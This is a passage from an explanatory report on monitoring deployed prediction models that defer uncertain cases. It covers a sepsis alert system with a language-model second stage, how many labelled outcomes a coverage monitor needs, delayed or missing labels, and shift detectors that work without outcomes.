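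*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that does defer, but to another model. A risk score of at least 0.75 triggers an alert directly, and scores between 0.5 and 0.75 go to a language model, which extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes. A calculator uses them to rank possible diagnoses. For these scores, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

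The hospitals deployed this version in May 2024. In the first 754 emergency visits studied, 58.2% of its alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions detected 70.8% of sepsis cases. The band of scores selects only cases close to the decision threshold, so if COMPOSER gives a patient with sepsis a score of 0.2, the language model never receives the case.

Neither version uses the bootstrap, a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, and a risk score has no interval, so there is no coverage to measure. It is unclear whether anyone has published live coverage for a deployed system that uses one of those three methods. The evidence on them comes from tests on existing data, such as the winter replay.

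### How many outcomes does a monitor need?

The most direct way to notice failure is to keep counting misses. With 200 labelled cases and a true coverage of 95%, a developer should expect 10 misses, give or take about 3. If coverage falls to 90%, the expected number is 20. The alarm level determines how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it notices the fall:

| Alarm level, per 200 cases | False alarm in one batch | At least one false alarm in 12 batches | Notices 90% coverage in one batch |
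|---|---|---|---|
| 16 misses | 4.4% | 42% | 86% |
| 19 misses | 0.6% | 7% | 63% |

These figures assume independent cases, but one unusual day can cause many misses in hourly air-quality readings, so 200 hours of readings contain less information than 200 separate mixes.

Small groups are much harder to monitor. If 20 of the 200 mixes are slag-rich, the expected number of misses among them is one at 95% coverage and four at 80%. An alarm set at four misses would detect the fall to 80% only 59% of the time. Small shifts are also hard to detect. A fall from 95% to 92.5% adds only five expected misses per 200 cases, and an alarm set at 16 misses would fail to detect it more often than not. In controlled tests of models that act only when confident enough, *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a detection rate of only 11.3% within 2,000 checks for a conditional shift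 of 2.5%.

The size of the errors contains more information than the number of misses. Lawal and colleagues recommend comparing errors after release with those on validation data. If errors are normal and the intervals keep their width, a fall from 95% to 90% coverage means that the error variance has risen by 42%. With 200 cases, the rise in variance is about 4.2 standard errors, while the fall in coverage is 3.2. This advantage depends on the errors being close to normal, since a few extreme errors can distort the variance estimate.

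The developer should also apply the deferral rule to the validation data first and use the coverage of the remaining cases as the baseline for comparison. Even without a shift, coverage among answered cases can be below 95%. Rubi and Katz found a median coverage of 88.7% among the cases left after applying a width threshold. At that coverage, 200 answered cases would have about 23 misses, and both alarms in the table would usually go off.

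### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Monitoring has to wait for measured outcomes. If the producer casts 20 test mixes a week and measures their strength after 90 days, it takes about 23 weeks to get the first 200 results after a change of slag supplier. Until then, the model keeps using the old threshold, and adaptive conformal inference has too few new outcomes to correct the intervals reliably.

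Boussina and colleagues check COMPOSER's sensitivity and the share of correct alerts every two weeks. Their definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a new patient's label takes days to determine. The alert may also influence the label, because it can prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics. A rise in the share of correct alerts could therefore partly reflect a change in treatment.

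Deferral also affects which outcomes anyone records. The engineer orders test batches for deferred mixes, but the producer may ship the others untested. Monitoring would then cover only mixes with wide intervals, while the dangerous errors occur in mixes with narrow intervals. Coverage could be 99% for the deferred mixes and 80% for those the model answered.

Testing a random sample of the answered cases solves this problem but requires extra test batches. If the model answers 800 of 1,000 orders, testing 5% of those 800 gives 40 outcomes, and a coverage estimate of 95% then has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. To get 200 outcomes, the producer would have to test a quarter of the answered orders, which doubles the number of test batches if every deferred order already needs one. The sample has to be random because testing only the answered mixes that look suspicious will probably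 make coverage look worse than it is.

### Signals that need no outcomes

Some changes can be detected before any outcomes are known. For COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues track the median of every input and check that it stays within limits set from the training data. But a median can miss a change that affects a minority of cases. If slag-rich mixes rose from 10% to 40% of orders, the median slag content would still be that of an ordinary mix. Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and treating a change as a reason to update the model. The concrete producer could track its deferral rate for the same purpose, and would also see immediately if the workload was growing.

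Saeed and colleagues compared several monitors on simulated streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 shifted ones. They set each alarm to go off in at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift. The table shows how often three of the monitors detected each shift with the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| What the monitor tracks | New subject areas | Requests no option covers | Different answer frequencies | Altered option lists | False alarms |
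|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 98% | 98% | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97% | 98% | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Frequency of each predicted answer | 97% | 94% | 95% | 70% | 6% |

When only the frequencies of the answers changed, each case still looked ordinary and the models stayed as confident as before. Counting how often the models predicted each answer revealed the change after about 37 cases. The change did not lower the models' accuracy in the study, so missing it would often have done little harm.

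None of these monitors can detect a purely conditional shift, such as the change of slag supplier. With a fixed model, interval width, the predicted answer and the decision to defer depend only on the input, so their distributions stay the same if the input distribution does. Rabanser advises pairing abstention with safeguards such as shift detection, but a detector can catch this kind of shift only if it uses outcomes.

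### What an alarm can achieve

An alarm helps only if a safer rule is available. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm and compared the results with a fixed threshold. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams that exceeded the target of 10% errors among answered cases fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that no option covered, the stricter threshold removed answers from the smaller model without making the rest safer. Its answer rate fell from 14% to 5%, while the share of streams over the target rose from 20% to 38%.

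The developer can reset the threshold using new outcomes. When Priye and colleagues did this after a conditional shift of 5%, accuracy among the answered cases returned to 91.3%, but the answer rate roughly halved. After a shift of 10%, the new rule deferred every case.

The number of labelled answers needed depends on how close the new error rate is to the target. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of answers are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, Priye and colleagues calculate that 179 labelled answers give an 80% chance of passing the test. Passing it separately for 50 groups, such as 50 families of recipes, takes 450 labelled answers per group. If the true error rate is 9%, which still meets the target, each group needs 13,407.
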